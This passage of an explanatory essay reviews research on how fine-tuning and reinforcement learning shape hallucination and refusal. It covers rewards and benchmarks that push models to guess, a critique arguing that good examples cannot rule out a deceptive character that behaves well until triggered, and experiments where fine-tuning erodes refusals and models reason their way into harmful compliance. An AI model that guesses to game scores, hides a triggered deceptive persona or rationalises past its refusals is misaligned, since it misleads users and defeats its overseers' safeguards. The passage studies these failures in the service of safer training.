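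Training only on facts the base model consistently got right wasn't best either. It gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for training on facts the base model got right with some prompts but not others. Fine-tuning evidently taught the model to use its less certain knowledge more reliably, which is more than a change of style.

### Where guesses come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the mechanism more directly. They proposed that a model which can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions learns the best single response to all of them:

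$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the demonstrated answer or the reward for question $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. With next-token loss, the best blind guess matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar questions in training. The model should then make the same guess on new unfamiliar questions.

The team checked this with Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The models trained on these sets both favoured the correct letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

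They then fine-tuned the model separately on three sets of trivia questions and answers. When every answer in the set was true, the model increasingly gave wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the set answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and the model's use of the phrase didn't depend on familiarity either. This is the pattern in the second row of the worked example.

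So SFT can teach a model when to admit ignorance, if someone first probes it to find out what it doesn't know. Schulman had thought that imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so. Gekhman's team tried the same remedy on their half-unknown dataset, replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". From their figures we can work out what happened to every 100 test questions:

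| Demonstrated answer to unknown questions | Epochs | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| The true answer | 50 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The relabelled data cut wrong answers by more than half and made accuracy on the questions the model answered much less sensitive to long training. It also removed some right answers, so the model was declining to answer somewhat too often.

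This is a good reply to the claim that truthfulness requires another loss. But the other half of Goldberg's argument still holds, since probing means checking the model's own answers against the truth. The method is also much easier for short answers. A biography may contain ten facts the model can state correctly and five it can't, and Kang and colleagues point out that writing demonstrations that omit only those five could be expensive.

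### Rewards that encourage guessing

Rewards don't automatically make a model honest about what it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns $R$, a wrong one loses $c$, and "I don't know" earns $a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains from answering when

$$pR - (1-p)c > a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{a+c}{R+c}$$

Kang's team used reinforcement learning to train models, giving 2 points for a correct answer ($R = 2$) and deducting 3 for a wrong one ($c = 3$). When "I don't know" earned 0, answering was worthwhile only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, any chance of being right made answering worthwhile, and the model guessed.

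*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks use the second kind of scoring, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who select for high scores will tend to get models that guess. The usual reward for automatically checked mathematics, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, also favours guessing whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination would be enough.

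Reinforcement learning also can't reward "I don't know" if the model never gives that answer, which is why Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations of it. Schulman acknowledged that the reward model OpenAI then used for RLHF predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but not how much better it was. People also tend to approve of answers that sound right, whether or not they can check them.

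A reward model can suffer from the same mismatch as a demonstrator. If its training data give high scores to claims it can't verify, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang's team compared two reward models built from Llama 2 7B. They trained one on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on answers from Llama 2 7B itself, with an automatic fact checker scoring both sets. In the second set, topics unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the writer, so the answers about them were mostly wrong and scored badly. These are the shares of facts that were true in the finished models' answers:

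| Training | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

The SFT model invented a small yellow dog when asked about "Sam and Friends", a puppet show. The model trained with the better reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. Across both tasks, the second model gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. However, the SFT model was trained on reference texts that weren't adapted to its knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show how well training on demonstrations matched to its knowledge could have worked.

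### Guessing begins in pretraining

Fine-tuning isn't the only source of false answers. Kalai's team also proves that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its pretraining text contains none. The proof turns the model into a judge of whether statements are true. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this judge on an equal mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and random false ones. The share of false statements the model writes is then at least

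$$2 \times (\text{judge's error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which Kalai's team argues is small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people missing from the training text the judge can do no better than chance, and its error rate is about one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and nearly every such birthday the model states will be wrong. A related result says that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

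A model could avoid all these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would be a poor match for text in which people state birthdays. The proof covers any method of fitting the distribution of text, so the errors don't come from predicting one token at a time. The proof also doesn't rule out fixing them with matched demonstrations, which change the text that the model has to fit.

### A few good examples and a deceptive character

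The mismatch argument matters less for refusal, because a demonstrator can often tell from the request alone whether the assistant should refuse. Imitation teaches some of this behaviour. As Gudibande's team trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, their models produced less toxic text and learned to decline requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. LIMA, which was trained on demonstrations, answered most sensitive prompts safely, but was much less reliable when the user had malicious intent.

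A 2023 forum critique of LIMA, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that a small set of good examples can't determine how a model will behave in other situations. A base model has learned from text by all sorts of people, some of them harmful or dishonest. The good examples could come from a helpful person, but also from a deceptive person who behaves well until some trigger makes it worthwhile to behave badly.

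We can put this in terms of probability. If we treat the model as uncertain which character it is writing, then after training

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{deceptive})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{good})}$$

If both characters would write the same examples, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability on openly harmful characters, 9% on good ones and 1% on deceptive ones. Examples that rule out the openly harmful characters leave 90% on good ones and 10% on deceptive ones, and more examples of the same kind won't improve this.

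The critique's reason for exempting RLHF, that it stops the model from being a predictor of text, isn't convincing. RLHF reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards, and two characters that give the same answers to the training prompts earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't separate them either. RLHF could help if one of its prompts happened to set off the bad behaviour, since the reward would count against it even if nobody had foreseen it. But a demonstration of a good answer to that prompt would also count against the deceptive character, so RLHF's advantage comes from testing the model on many prompts.

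The critique gives a reason for concern but doesn't measure how likely such a character is. Gradient descent may not update a model the way the formula assumes, and nobody has established that a model is a mixture of characters in this sense. The critic also concedes that LIMA doesn't specify how safe a "sufficiently" tuned model has to be, and that responding safely 80% of the time might count.

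### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Lin's team found that tuned and base models differ most near the start of an answer. Researchers have noticed something similar in safety training, and call it shallow when the model's behaviour depends mainly on the first few tokens. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that helps explain why. They define an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model's answer will be acceptable. At each point in an answer, the effect on $S$ of a small change to the token scores is proportional to

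$$a(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the probability that the answer will end acceptably, given what the model has written so far. Before the first word the outcome may be quite open. If $a$ is 0.5, the product is 0.25. After a few words of refusal $a$ may be 0.99, which makes the product about 0.01. A given change in the scores therefore matters about 25 times as much at the start.

This suggests why refusals may be fragile when a model learns them from demonstrations that refuse from the first word. These demonstrations train the model to open with a refusal, but give it no practice at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. A developer could provide that practice with the same loss by writing answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, counting the loss only on the refusal so that the model isn't trained to produce the harmful opening. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers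 has a similar gap, because a model that almost never begins a harmful answer gets almost no practice at stopping one.

### How later fine-tuning erodes safety

Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why safety training wears off. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data, or even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safeguards. This happens to models trained with RLHF as well as SFT, so training on judged answers doesn't make refusals permanent.

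Part of the explanation lies in the next-token loss. Each update changes a token's score in proportion to

$$p - \pi$$

where $p$ is the token's probability in the new data and $\pi$ is its probability under the model. Training therefore lowers the scores of whatever the model already predicts, unless the new data contain it too. Huang's team separates the pull of the new data, which they call the driving force, from this push away from the model's present behaviour, which they call the rebound force. In the simplest version of their theory the rebound is

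$$-a\sum_i (\pi_i^{+})^2 + (1-a)\sum_i (\pi_i^{-})^2$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's token probabilities in answers that end acceptably and unacceptably. A negative value pushes the model towards unacceptable answers. The sum of squares is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. For a model that behaves acceptably 95% of the time, the first term is −0.95 in the one case and −0.095 in the other. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should thus lose it more easily than one that has learned many ways to refuse.

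The team reports experiments on safety training that fit this prediction. They also found that a model relearned its lost behaviour faster than it had first learned it, so some effect of the earlier training remained. The theory assumes that updates are small and that the influence of training examples on one another stays roughly stable. Varied prompts helped with generalisation, and the theory gives developers a reason to vary the refusals in their demonstrations too.

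### Reasoning past a refusal

In their reasoning experiments, Ren and colleagues found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. They trained three base models on mathematics and then gave them harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, with GPT-4.1 judging the responses. After training on solutions with long reasoning, all three models complied much more often. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning weakened refusals much less, so the mathematics was not the main cause.

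Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards they tended to start with a warning, write a justification such as an educational purpose, and then provide the harmful content with caveats. A program that searched for such justifications found them in 6.3% of responses from the base model, 31.0% after training without reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. Across saved copies of the model trained on long reasoning, the frequency of these justifications closely tracked the rate of harmful compliance (correlation 0.979). The same training could have produced both, so the correlation doesn't prove that the justifications caused the compliance.

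The models had received no separate safety training, and the mathematics data contained no refusals to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding refusals in the same long style would have prevented the damage. It also varied the data but not the loss, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning on mathematics would have been safer.

Ren's team suspects that the habit of trying one approach after another, which may have helped the models in other subjects, also weakened their refusals. When a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own refusal. Truthfulness didn't suffer in the same way. On HaluEval, one of the team's truthfulness tests, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 54.7% to 72.8% after the training that weakened its refusals.
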